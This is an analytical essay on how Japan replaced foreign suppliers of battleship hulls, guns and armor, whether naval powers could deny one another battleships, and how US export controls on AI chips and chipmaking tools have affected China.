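Kure began a four-year program in 1900 to equip itself to make 12-inch guns. The armor plant took longer to win approval because the upper house of parliament rejected it in early 1901. That November many members were due to attend the opening of the state steelworks at Yawata, so the navy invited them to Kure as well and showed them a 6-inch trial plate it had tested with gunfire. Parliament approved the plant in February 1902. The navy had budgeted 6.29 million yen, or about $3.1 million, close to what Carnegie had spent on its armor plant in Pennsylvania.

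Between August 1903 and November 1904, Kure rebuilt its third slipway, which the navy had decided to lengthen to 225 meters, long enough for a battleship. Chida suspects the earlier slipway barely existed. The navy had reported finishing a full-size slipway there in 1894, but the cost was suspiciously low and Kure seems never to have built a ship on it. If the report was false, it would have helped the navy get money for a larger slipway later.

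During Japan's war with China in 1894–95, a diplomatic dispute held up a shipment of weapons at Singapore. Hayashi (1990), in *Transfer and Self-Reliance in Iron and Steel Technology*, treats this delay as the impetus for the Yawata steelworks. Yawata's first blast furnace, built to a foreign design, produced about half of its planned 160 tons a day, and the iron was too poor for steelmaking. The furnace shut down in July 1902, after less than 20 months. The government dismissed the senior foreign engineers, Japanese engineers corrected the design, and a second furnace ran normally from 1904.

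Supplies failed again during the war with Russia. Neutral countries banned the export of warships to Japan, according to a 1951 history in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. Armstrong and Vickers were building the battleships Kashima and Katori for Japan at the time, but Japan received them only after the war. The navy therefore ordered two battleships, four armored cruisers and 25 destroyers from its own yards.

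Kure laid down the first of the cruisers, Tsukuba, in January 1905 and finished it in two years. At 13,750 tons, Tsukuba was more than three times the size of Hashidate, until then the largest warship built in Japan. Its armor came from Kure, and its four 12-inch guns were the first made in Japan (Nagura 2013, *A study on the supply of naval weapons*). But Kure built Tsukuba in a wartime emergency, so the battleship Aki is probably a better guide to what Japanese yards could normally do. Aki took from 1906 to 1911 to build, and by then its mixture of 12-inch and 10-inch guns was out of date.

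### A steelworks half owned by its suppliers

In 1907 Armstrong, Vickers and a Hokkaido coal company founded Japan Steel Works at Muroran, a port in northern Japan. The two British firms held half the shares between them, and their agents helped run the company. The navy strongly backed the company because it wanted a second source of heavy guns and gun steel besides Kure. Otago Witness' *Guns for Japan* (1909), a short press report, stated that the forging works were almost complete by March 1909 and that Japan had ordered a large number of gun mountings from Armstrong. Kure could make heavy guns by then, but the navy evidently still needed foreign help with mountings, which were also the slowest item to obtain in Britain.

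According to Nagura, the partners in Japan Steel Works wanted different things and quarreled constantly. The head of the coal company ran the joint firm almost single-handedly until 1910, when Yamanouchi became chairman. At a shareholders' meeting in 1913, Yamanouchi spent most of a speech attacking the two British firms' agents for their rivalry with each other. Despite the quarrels, British engineers taught staff at Muroran to make heavy guns. Three British firms also owned an explosives company at Hiratsuka, near Yokohama. It made propellant for the navy's guns and later became the navy's own powder factory.

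### The Kongō contract

In November 1909 Britain laid down the battlecruiser Lion, which was far more powerful than the 19,000-ton ship Japanese designers were planning. The Japanese navy abandoned its design, obtained technical help from the Admiralty, and settled on a modified Lion of 27,500 tons (Payne 1978, *Japanese Battle-cruiser Kongo*). It decided to order the first ship, Kongō, in Britain.

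Only Armstrong and Vickers could bid, because Japan limited the bidding from the start to firms that could make the hull, armor and guns themselves. When it ordered Kashima and Katori, it had applied that rule only in a second round of bidding. Vickers won in November 1910. The price was about £2.5 million, according to Dominion's *Japan's Next Warship* (1911). Vickers had to build every part in England, including the armor, guns and mountings, and could not subcontract any of the work.

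Vickers had an advantage because it could make 14-inch guns. It also paid Matsumoto Kazu, the vice-admiral who headed the navy's technical department. The payment became public in 1914, in a bribery scandal that had begun with the German firm Siemens. Nagura found that Armstrong's side had sent Yamanouchi about 60,000 yen in 1910, which he described as thanks for unpaid advice to Japan Steel Works. After Vickers won the contract, Yamanouchi sent a colleague to Britain and obtained a commission for Japan Steel Works of 2.5 percent of the price, about £62,500.

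The Kongō contract included the ship's drawings because the navy already intended to build sister ships at home, and a Japanese yard laid down the first of these before Vickers had launched Kongō. According to Payne, the navy also wanted its constructors to study the latest British methods. Insisting that one firm make everything may have served the same purpose, since Japan could then study a complete ship without dealing with many suppliers. Manawatu Herald's *Japanese Dreadnought* (1910) instead presents the order as a gesture of appreciation for the Anglo-Japanese alliance, made while Japan's own naval yards were idle. The alliance probably helped, but it cannot be the main explanation, given the navy's plans to build the sister ships in Japan.

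Japan also acquired the design of the guns. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Vickers design dates to November 1910, and both sides called it a 12-inch gun in their papers to hide its true size. Vickers supplied complete guns and separate forgings for a few years, but Kure and Muroran made most of the roughly 100 guns. Vickers was selling Japan a larger gun than the 13.5-inch guns on the Royal Navy's own battlecruisers, Lion and its successor Tiger.

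The mountings mattered at least as much. The University of Tokyo holds ten handwritten sheets in Japanese on how to assemble and finish Kongō's turrets. After the Second World War, American investigators found that all of Japan's 14-inch and 16-inch turrets were copies of those Vickers had built for Kongō, with some improvements such as better barriers against flash from an explosion.

The evidence on armor is less direct. In the 1940s the Japanese navy still used names such as Vickers Cemented and New Vickers Non-Cemented for its heavy plate. The basic methods for making it evidently came from Vickers, but the names do not show whether Japan acquired those methods through the Kongō contract or separately.

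Navypedia's *Kongo battlecruisers* gives the dates for all four ships:

| Ship | Builder | Laid down | Completed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongō | Vickers, Barrow | January 1911 | August 1913 | 31 |
| Hiei | Yokosuka navy yard | November 1911 | August 1914 | 33 |
| Kirishima | Mitsubishi, Nagasaki | March 1912 | April 1915 | 37 |
| Haruna | Kawasaki, Kobe | March 1912 | April 1915 | 37 |

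Yokosuka took only two months longer than Vickers. The private yards took six months longer, which is still impressive for Kawasaki. Haruna was more than 20 times as large as the dispatch boat Yodo, finished in 1908, which was the first warship of more than 1,000 tons from any private Japanese yard, according to Kawasaki's *Read the history* page.

### What Japan still imported

The *Proceedings* article puts the imported share of Haruna's materials at 30 percent. It introduces the figure with "it is said", and the share could refer to either weight or cost, so it is only a rough indication. It is still consistent with the trade figures. Ikeda (1984), in *On the Munitions Industry in Japan 1906-1913*, finds that Japan bought far fewer finished warships abroad in those years but more materials, machines and other arms. Its total foreign spending on munitions therefore did not generally fall.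 Japan had replaced British shipyards before it replaced those shipyards' suppliers.

The First World War sped up the replacement of British suppliers because British firms had to concentrate on their own country's needs. Nagura calls the war a "watershed" in their relations with Japan Steel Works. Trevelyan, a senior engineer whom Armstrong had sent to Muroran, went home and could not return, and Armstrong had trouble sending a replacement. Large castings that another British specialist supervised turned out poorly. Muroran's 14-inch guns did not always meet the navy's specifications, but its output grew to exceed Kure's. British export restrictions also affected small items. The Japanese foreign ministry's files on the embargo include a record, JACAR's *Uraga Dock Co., Ltd*, about high-speed steel and drills for a single dockyard.

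Kure laid down Nagato in 1917. By 1920 the navy minister, Katō, was boasting that all his new warships were 100 percent Japanese-built. This was probably fair for the hulls, guns and armor, but less so for the raw materials. Hayashi notes that Japanese steelmakers, whose steel capacity exceeded their supply of pig iron, imported scrap from the United States and pig iron from India.

Japan built Yamato in great secrecy and completed it in December 1941. Yamato and its sister ship Musashi were the largest battleships ever built. According to the *Proceedings* article, Yamato was entirely a Japanese product, including its 18.1-inch guns, the largest on any battleship.

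### How good was the armor?

After World War II, the US Navy shipped 18 heavy plates from Japan to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, and chose 12 for firing tests. *Ballistic Tests and Metallurgical Examination of Japanese Heavy Armor Plate* (DeRocher and Meyer, 1947) gives the results. The plates ranged from 3 to 26 inches thick. Crews fixed each plate about 400 feet from a gun, usually tilting it by 30 or 35 degrees, and piled sand behind it. They fired magnetized armor-piercing shells through coils of wire to measure the shells' speed, and estimated the lowest speed at which a shell would get through the plate.

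The engineers expressed this speed as a percentage of the speed that a standard formula predicted for a plate of that thickness. The scores are comparable only when the tests used the same kind of plate, shell and angle, so each Japanese plate is best compared with the average American plate tested under the same conditions.

| Plates tested | Japanese score | US average |
|---|---|---|
| Face-hardened, 7.25 inches | 118 | 112.8 |
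| Face-hardened, 13 inches | 87 | 89.7 |
| Face-hardened, 15 inches | 82 | 89.6 |
| Face-hardened, 26 inches | 90 | No US plate this thick |
| Uniform, 3 to 3.25 inches (three plates) | 101 to 107 | 110.6 to 111.8 |
| Uniform, 6 to 7 inches (three plates) | 94 to 98 | 105.4 to 107.2 |
| Uniform, 9.75 inches | 94 to 95 | 96.3 |
| Uniform, 12 inches | 91 | 95.1, for 13.5 inches |

Ten of the 12 plates were worse than average American armor. A shell could penetrate the 15-inch plate at a speed about 8.5 percent lower than it needed for the equivalent American plate, or with about 16 percent less energy. The 7.25-inch plate was as good as the best American armor, and DeRocher and Meyer could not fully explain why.

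The 26-inch plate matches the turret fronts of the Yamato class. According to one calculation, no modern American 16-inch shell could have penetrated it at any range if it sloped at about 45 degrees, as it was assumed to on the ship. But the plate broke in half both when a shell got through and when one did not, and a break like that in battle might have disabled the turret.

The laboratory found a lot of slag and other dirt in the steel. The face-hardened plates had soft faces, and their hard layer was only 20.5 to 26 percent of the thickness, though the Japanese makers had aimed for 30 to 33 percent. None of these plates had a carburized face. Some of the thinner plates contained copper because Japan was short of nickel.

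The tested plates may not represent the armor on Japanese ships, because they came from a Japanese proving ground and from Kure, where trial plates and rejects might well end up. A German 12-inch plate also scored slightly below the Japanese one, although a German 15-inch plate scored far above its Japanese counterpart. Still, the tests suggest that Japan was having trouble with the metallurgy some 40 years after Tsukuba. But its navy could equip battleships with such armor, and that matters more than matching American quality when judging whether foreign suppliers could have denied Japan battleships.

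### Substitution times for hulls, guns and armor

Substitution time is the number of years a state needs to replace a foreign supplier with its own production. It depends heavily on the starting date, so the table gives two counts, one from the first training or study abroad aimed at battleships and one from the year Japan funded or started the necessary plant. "First ship" refers to Tsukuba. "Mainly domestic" means that Japan could supply most of the item for its largest ships. The dates for that stage are judgments. The table uses 1915 for hulls, when the last two Kongō-class ships entered service, and 1920 for guns and armor, when Kure completed Nagato.

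| Item | Study abroad | Plant | First ship | Mainly domestic | Years, plant to first ship | Years, study to mainly domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulls | 1894 | 1903 | 1907 | 1915 | 4 | 21 |
| Heavy guns | 1893 | 1900 | 1907 | 1920 | 7 | 27 |
| Heavy armor | 1900 | 1902 | 1907 | 1920 | 5 | 20 |

The four to seven years between plant and first ship look short because Japan had already trained many of the people it needed. Armor also looks quick because, by 1900, Kure had been making special steel for several years and the navy had men who knew British gun factories well. Mountings probably took the longest, but they are harder to date because Japan was still copying Kongō's turrets when it built Nagato.

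Japan also had to catch up with a standard that kept rising. In 1907 it could make 12-inch guns, which were then the standard for battleships. Three years later it went back to Vickers for a 14-inch design. Japan had this British help for most of the period, so a country under embargo, such as China in advanced chips, would probably need longer than Japan did to replace its suppliers.

### Why Britain helped, and whether refusal would have worked

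The Admiralty was willing to give technical help with Kongō because Britain had been allied with Japan since 1902, and a strong Japanese fleet in the Pacific let Britain keep more of its own battleships near Germany. But much of the initiative came from Armstrong and Vickers. Spear (2023), in *Foreign Policies for Selling Armaments to Asia*, finds that the two companies used their own agents to build relationships with Asian governments, independently of the British government.

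The British companies each had reasons to teach Japan to do without them. A battleship order was worth millions of pounds, and a share in Japan Steel Works offered income after the orders for complete ships stopped. Krupp's experience had also shown the risk of refusing to share knowledge. If Armstrong had refused to teach, Vickers could have offered to. If both had refused, Japan could have turned to other countries, since French, German and Italian yards had all supplied cruisers for the fleet that fought Russia.

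A British refusal in 1910 would probably have delayed Japan by a few years. Japan already had slipways, an armor plant, a second gun works and home-built ships with 12-inch guns. It would have lacked the Kongō drawings and the 14-inch gun design, and its own plan was for a much weaker ship. American and German firms were already competing to sell battleships to South America, so Japan could also have sought help elsewhere. When British help declined during the First World War, Muroran produced more guns, though their quality was uneven.

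If every major shipbuilding country had refused to sell Japan battleships in 1893, the effect could have been far greater. Even with British training, Japan did not complete its first large armored ship with home-made heavy guns until 1907, two years after the war with Russia ended. A joint refusal would only have delayed Japan, but without foreign battleships it would have had none for that war and might not have been able to fight it. Such a coalition was unlikely, though, because the shipbuilding countries were competing for customers and Britain soon came to want Japan as a counterweight to Russia.

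Supply interruptions during Japan's wars with China and Russia pushed it to build more at home. Afterward, a country that wanted to pressure Japan had to target materials further up the supply chain, such as scrap and ore. The United States banned exports of scrap steel to Japan in October 1940, two months after Kure had launched Yamato.

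## Why the great powers could not deny each other battleships

Britain could probably have delayed Japan by a few years if it had refused to help, but it had no such hold over Germany, France or the United States. The argument that the established naval powers could not deny one another battleships rests on three premises:

1. Each power had makers of armor, heavy guns, mountings and hulls on its own soil.
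2. The best armor processes had crossed borders under license, so no power's own plate was far behind the rest.
3. States paid to keep more plants open than peacetime orders required, so they had something to fall back on in a war.

If all three conditions hold, a government that refuses to sell costs its own firms some business and has almost no effect on its rival's building program. The conditions held fairly well before 1914 and less well by the late 1930s.

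### Home works, licenses and spare plants

Italy, Russia and Japan had the weakest claim to home production in 1914, because their gun works still depended on foreign firms. Italy is the most awkward case, because it was formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary while two British firms, Armstrong and Vickers, helped make its heavy guns. Britain could have told the firms to stop, but the works were in Italy and employed Italians, and the Italian government could have taken them over. Italy would have lost expert advice and some parts, but it could still have made heavy guns.

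Russia lost some foreign suppliers when the war began. The German firm Vulcan had supplied the boilers for Novik, Russia's fastest destroyer, and Blohm & Voss of Hamburg had been running one of the main yards in St Petersburg. Russia still completed seven dreadnoughts between 1914 and 1917. It never finished four larger battlecruisers with 14-inch guns, but the loss of German parts was only part of the reason. The army had also called up shipyard workers, the railways were in chaos and there was mass industrial unrest.

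Home production matters more to the argument than licensing, because without Krupp's process the other powers would still have had Harvey plate. Navies kept some technology from their rivals, especially the equipment for aiming guns, but a rival without it could still build a battleship, though its guns would be less accurate.

There is strong evidence that governments supported spare plants before 1914. The US Navy split its armor orders to keep three makers in business, and Russia kept its Kolpino works despite the cost. In Britain, according to Arming All Sides, the Admiralty and the War Office encouraged the Coventry Ordnance Works as a check on Vickers and Armstrong. In the slump of the 1920s, the British government financed the merger in which Vickers rescued Armstrong. That saved some capacity but left Britain with one large naval gunmaker instead of two.

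British armor capacity shrank after the Washington Treaty stopped most battleship orders. In 1938 the Admiralty had to order about 12,000 tons of armor, mainly for aircraft carriers and cruisers, from the Witkowitz works in Czechoslovakia, which had armored Austria-Hungary's dreadnoughts. Germany occupied the area in March 1939 and could have stopped the remaining deliveries, but it let some of them continue. Britain could still armor its new battleships itself, but it had become more vulnerable to a foreign refusal. Twenty-five years earlier, five British firms had rolled heavy armor, and such a refusal would hardly have mattered.

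### Nickel

A country with its own armor works still needed nickel, which made up about 4 percent of Krupp armor. Before the First World War, most of the world's nickel came from around Sudbury in Ontario, and most of the rest came from the French colony of New Caledonia in the Pacific. Three companies dominated the trade, the American International Nickel, the British Mond Nickel and the French Le Nickel. Germany mined very little. Nickel therefore looks like a much better chokepoint than armor or guns, because Britain, France and the United States together could control nearly all of it.

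Nickel was hard to deny to a rival because a battleship needed so little of it. HMS Dreadnought carried about 5,000 tons of armor, which would contain 200 tons of nickel at 4 percent. The world produced roughly 30,000 tons in 1913, so one ship's armor took less than 1 percent of a year's output, and a navy could store enough for several ships in a warehouse. Congress voted $1 million to buy nickel for armor as early as 1890. In 1933 Japan began minting coins of pure nickel, which gave it a reserve it could later melt down.

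Germany's experience under the British blockade is the best test of whether one great power could deny another battleships. The German government replaced nickel coins with iron ones. In August 1916 the German merchant submarine Deutschland left Baltimore with about 340 tons of nickel, enough for some 8,500 tons of armor. Much of it had probably started as Canadian ore, which International Nickel refined in New Jersey. The news caused an uproar in Canada and added to the pressure on the company to refine its ore there. Despite the blockade, Germany completed the battleships Bayern and Baden and the battlecruiser Hindenburg in 1916 and 1917.

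The shortage still did some harm, since guns, shells and engines needed nickel too. In the Second World War, Japanese makers put copper in some of their thinner plates because they were short of nickel. But if a buyer had planned ahead, a nickel supplier could only make its armor somewhat worse or more expensive. Raw materials with few suppliers seem to have given more leverage than finished armor did, though not enough to stop an established power from building battleships.

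### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

After 1918, the victors used the Treaty of Versailles to take away Germany's ability to build battleships. The treaty left the German navy six battleships from before the dreadnought era, limited any replacement to 10,000 tons, and banned submarines. German firms could make weapons only in works that the Allies had approved, and Germany could not import or export arms.

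The Allies let Krupp keep making heavy guns, but only in small numbers. Allied inspectors had the firm destroy most of its other arms-making equipment, about 9,300 machines by Krupp's own count. The inspectors stayed until early 1927.

Like a supplier's refusal to sell, the ban on imports would have meant little on its own to a country that had armed its entire fleet from Krupp's works. It mattered because the Allies were also closing down German production, and they could send inspectors into Essen only because Germany had lost the war. No government could have done this to a rival in peacetime by withholding exports.

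Krupp kept its steelworks and many of its engineers. It turned to making locomotives and other civilian goods, while some of its designers continued to work on weapons. It bought a large stake in the Swedish gunmaker Bofors, where its engineers could develop artillery outside Germany. Krupp's shipyard at Kiel co-owned an office in The Hague, founded in 1922, that designed submarines for foreign navies.

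For large ships, the permitted work may have been more useful than the secret work. In 1929 Germany laid down the armored ship Deutschland, which carried six 11-inch guns from Krupp and somewhat exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The ship and its two sisters gave Krupp renewed practice with heavy guns and turrets.

Hitler renounced the Treaty of Versailles' military limits in March 1935, and in June Britain agreed to a German fleet 35 percent as large as its own. Gneisenau, with nine 11-inch guns, entered service in 1938. Bismarck, with eight 15-inch guns, followed in August 1940. Germany thus had one of the world's most powerful battleships about five years after its agreement with Britain. Japan had taken at least 20 years to learn to make most of its own heavy guns and armor. Germany went faster mainly because it still had the people who knew how to use the machines that inspectors had destroyed.

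### What the Soviet Union tried to buy

The Soviet Union inherited the tsar's armor and gun works, but revolution and civil war had wrecked much of the fleet, and many of its experienced officers were gone. The largest warships it built before 1938 were cruisers of about 8,000 tons. Around the end of 1935, it abruptly shifted its plans from submarines and coastal defense to battleships. Rohwer, in *The Development of Strategic Concepts and Shipbuilding Programmes for the Soviet Navy*, infers that only Stalin could have ordered the change. The plan of August 1939 called for 15 battleships and 16 battlecruisers, while the other six main naval powers together had 40 such ships under construction or planned.

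Soviet buyers looked for help in several countries:

| What the Soviet Union wanted | Supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a 42,000-ton battleship, 1935 | Ansaldo, Italy | Delivered in July 1936 |
| Armor, 16-inch guns and other battleship parts, 1937 | Bethlehem, United States | No contract |
| A complete battleship, 1937–39 | Gibbs & Cox and American yards | Several designs, no ship |
| Turbines for one ship and a pattern to copy | Brown Boveri, Switzerland | Three of four delivered in 1939 |
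| Three heavy cruisers, armor plate and heavy guns, 1939 | Germany | One unfinished cruiser, delivered in 1940 |
| Six 15-inch turrets, 1940 | Germany | Offered, then canceled |

Germany could offer the turrets only because it had canceled its own large ships when the war began. The Soviet navy redesigned two battlecruisers to carry them, but the turrets never came, so accepting the offer left the ships more dependent on Germany than before.

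The Soviet negotiations in the United States were the most ambitious. In 1936 the Soviet government commissioned Sam Carp, who claimed to be Molotov's brother-in-law, to buy $100 million worth of battleships and other equipment, according to Press Association's *Soviet Warships* (1939). By August 1937 a Soviet commission was negotiating for a 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns, to be followed by three more ships. Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937) reported that the commission was also studying how Americans made guns and armor, and had invited technicians to help set up plants in Russia. Japan had done something similar with Armstrong and Vickers. That October, Evening Post's *Russian Navy* (1937) reported that the Soviets wanted, among other things, $50 million worth of turrets, armor, machinery and 16-inch guns for immediate shipment.

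### Who refused

The US government never formally refused. Joseph Green ran the State Department office that licensed arms exports. His *Memorandum by the Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions Control* records that he told Carp's attorney in 1937 that the government had no objection and that the obstacle was Bethlehem, which seemed unwilling to sign a contract.

The government could truthfully say that it was blocking nothing, but it withheld the help the buyers most needed. Green recorded that Admiral William Leahy, the Acting Secretary of the Navy, thought Bethlehem was holding back because it knew it could not do the work without constant help from the Navy. Leahy doubted that the company could make armor of the proper quality alone, and he believed that only the Navy's own arsenals could make 16-inch guns in the United States. The Navy would not help because Leahy considered prolonged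 cooperation on a foreign power's battleships contrary to government policy.

President Roosevelt favored the sale. After the Soviet ambassador spoke to him in late 1937, Carp's side was hopeful, and its attorney complained to Green that naval officers were obstructing the deal. Maddux (1976), in *United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's*, concludes that a president's policy depends on subordinate officers willing to carry it out. U.S. State Department records contain a less political explanation from Sutphen, a shipbuilder who had turned down an order for submarines. He said that no yard trusted Carp or his associates enough to sign with them. His explanation is plausible for a complete ship but less so for the 16-inch guns, which, according to Leahy, no private firm could have made for any customer.

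William Francis Gibbs, the naval architect whom the Soviet side approached in August 1937, would not draw plans until he had some sign that Washington approved. He got one, according to Yost's *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Office of Arms and Munitions*. Gibbs then designed a ship of about 60,000 tons, which he estimated was some 15,000 tons heavier than any existing battleship. Leahy admired the plans and told Green that the Navy might take the ship over if an emergency arose during construction. Britain had done this to the Ottomans in 1914, so even a signed contract might not have secured a battleship. According to the naval-history blog Warshipsresearch (2011), the US government would accept only a smaller version, of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

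Guns and the fire-control equipment for aiming them remained the main difficulty in 1939. A bill before Congress would have let the US government help Latin American countries arm themselves. Carp asked whether the bill could cover all "friendly nations", so that the Soviet Union could buy these items directly from the government. Green wrote in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Controls* that he saw no possibility of Congress agreeing.

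The same limits applied when a Soviet mission tried to buy destroyers. A May 1939 letter in U.S. State Department files shows that the Navy agreed to new designs but kept its modern guns and fire control off them. Henderson recorded in *Memorandum by the Assistant Chief of the Division of European Affairs* that the Soviet envoy, Konstantin Umansky, complained that the ships on offer dated from 1933. After Roosevelt intervened in July, Green recorded the naval advisers' view that the new terms would allow modern and efficient destroyers.

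The project ended that autumn. On 27 September, ten days after the Soviet Union invaded Poland, the Navy warned that American building programs would strain the country's shipyards to the limit. The U.S. State Department passed this warning on to Gibbs's firm in *The Secretary of State to Gibbs and Cox, Inc* and expressed "serious doubt" that anyone could build the Soviet ships. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Maritime Book Review* (2008), a blog review of a history of Stalin's fleet, says that the United States suspended cooperation after the invasion. Both reasons were probably real, but the lack of shipyard capacity was easier to state in a letter. By November, Gibbs told Green that he wanted only "to give the project a decent burial".

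### Armor for Sovetsky Soyuz

The Soviet Union had meanwhile started building its own battleships, laying down Sovetsky Soyuz in Leningrad in July 1938 and three sister ships by July 1940. Each was to displace about 59,000 metric tons and carry nine 16-inch guns and 23,306 tons of armor.

In 1939 Soviet plants were supposed to deliver 10,000 tons of armor. They delivered 1,800, and inspectors rejected more than half of it. That left less than 900 tons of usable plate, under 4 percent of what one battleship needed. Even at 10,000 tons a year, armoring all four ships would have taken more than nine years.

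Thickness was an even harder problem than quantity. The plants could not make cemented armor more than 230 millimeters (about 9 inches) thick. That was roughly enough for the side armor of the tsar's first dreadnoughts, but the belt on Sovetsky Soyuz was to be 375 to 420 millimeters thick and the turret fronts 495. In November 1940 the navy accepted uncemented plates wherever the design called for more than 200 millimeters. Naval Gazing (2020), another naval-history blog, explains that the makers tried to compensate by hardening the whole plate, which made it brittle.

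Soviet industry did better with guns, producing a working 16-inch gun that fired on German troops from a test mount near Leningrad during the war. But the turret shop at Nikolaev could not assemble the mountings properly, and the factory at Kharkov meant to copy the Swiss turbines never finished one. The shipyards had only half the workers they needed. At Molotovsk, inspectors found 70,000 poor-quality rivets in one hull, and the government canceled that ship in October 1940. When Germany invaded in June 1941, Sovetsky Soyuz was about 21 percent complete, and work stopped the next month.

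It is hard to say how much of this failure was due to foreign refusals. American help with armor in 1937 would have addressed the program's worst weakness and might have saved several years. But Stalin's purges had removed many of the navy's commanders and some of the leading engineers in its design offices and shipyards. American armor would not have fixed the rivets or supplied the missing workers, and the German invasion would still have stopped the work.

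The Soviet Union also tried to buy at a bad time. Argentina had received bids from five countries in 1908. By 1939 the United States expected to need all its own yards, Britain was buying armor abroad, and Germany was soon at war. A refusal had more effect because the Soviet Union had few other potential suppliers, although no group of governments had agreed to shut it out.

The established naval powers could not deny one another battleships, because each could build its own. Suppliers had some leverage over a power rebuilding from a low base, mainly in thick armor and the largest guns. The Soviet case suggests that refusing to sell these could delay the buyer by several years, but it is a single case, and much of the refusal in the United States came from officers and companies even though the US president wanted the sale to go through.

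## What export controls on chips and tools have denied China

Bethlehem failed to sell 16-inch guns to the Soviet Union even though no American law prohibited the sale. Since 2019, by contrast, the United States and its allies have written increasingly detailed rules to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from China. These rules have held China back, though it is hard to say how much. Washington has loosened some of them, and China has gotten around others through smuggling and overseas data centers.

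### From one machine to a whole industry

The Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy US pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a Dutch news report. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines, which were still available to them.

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export controls from individual products and companies to China's whole advanced chip industry. Sellers now needed a license to ship the fastest AI chips to China, or to ship tools to Chinese fabs making advanced chips. Americans also needed a license to work for those fabs. The rule covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and kept selling them to China.

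A revision in October 2023 dropped the connection test and relied mainly on a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 that applied to some chips. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but somewhat faster memory, so it is much more useful than its score suggests for running trained models, where memory is often the bottleneck.

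Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking tools as well. Japan's rules on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch rules on the more advanced immersion DUV machines followed in September. The delay gave Chinese fabs most of a year to place orders. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory and more tools to its controls.

US policy on finished chips then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license even for the H20. Washington relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 has the same score as the H100 and nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20. Chinese officials discouraged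 companies from buying the H20. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped its licensed H200 sales, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### How US law reaches foreign-made goods

TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, but US export law can apply to what they make. Under one rule, the law generally covers a foreign product going to China if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 percent of its value. A $60 million Dutch machine with $12 million of such parts would be at 20 percent, so this rule would not cover it.

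The other route, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain foreign goods made with listed American technology, software or equipment, regardless of the percentage of American content. Advanced fabs everywhere use tools from Applied Materials, Lam or KLA and design software from Synopsys or Cadence, so the rule can reach almost any advanced chip. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, and in October 2022 applied it to AI chips for China generally.

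The December 2024 rules extended this approach to chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The US government preferred to negotiate, though it could still have threatened ASML, because the company makes light sources in San Diego and would find it very hard to do without American parts.

The armor trade had no equivalent. Germany does not seem to have claimed any control over plate that British firms made using Krupp's process.

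### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress think negotiation has left too many gaps. In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses. The original bill gave the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' machines.

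According to IO+, the bill would also have tightened the rules on the most advanced DUV machines and barred ASML from supplying maintenance, software updates or spare parts for those already in China. Unlike an export ban, a servicing ban can reduce what a country is able to make with machines it already owns. Brazil also depended on foreign repairs for its dreadnoughts, but it could choose among several countries, whereas no other company knows ASML's machines as well as ASML does.

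Supporters attached the bill to the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They also attached two bills on finished chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips or monitor stocks of them.

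On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to go into the final package. By then negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reports that American officials would also have to negotiate with the main allies before imposing controls on foreign companies. Congressional leaders did not appear to have released the final text by 5 December, and both houses still had to vote on the package. The permission requirement could be a formality or a ban in practice, depending on how the government handles applications.

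The Dutch government opposed the bill throughout late November. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he also objected to restricting technology that cannot make AI chips, and promised to resist the bill even if Congress passed it. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in quarrels between Washington and its allies, but its account agrees with the Dutch one.

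Sjoerdsma's immediate aim was to get the bill out of the defense package, and he planned to seek support from other EU trade ministers (Xinhua, *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. The Hague Insider reported on the letter on 2 December (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and Scott gave his approval the next day.

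### What China has made and bought

The best evidence that the controls have limited China concerns the number of chips it can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control agency, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He published no method for the estimate, and his agency had a reason to present its controls as effective. The figure also left out chips that Huawei already had the parts for.

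The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reported in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million processor dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) for Huawei, which had ordered them through front companies. The report relied on what officials had said, so outsiders cannot check it. Huawei's best accelerator at the time used two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million accelerators. If both this figure and Kessler's are roughly right, one failure of enforcement supplied enough dies to match five years of domestic production.

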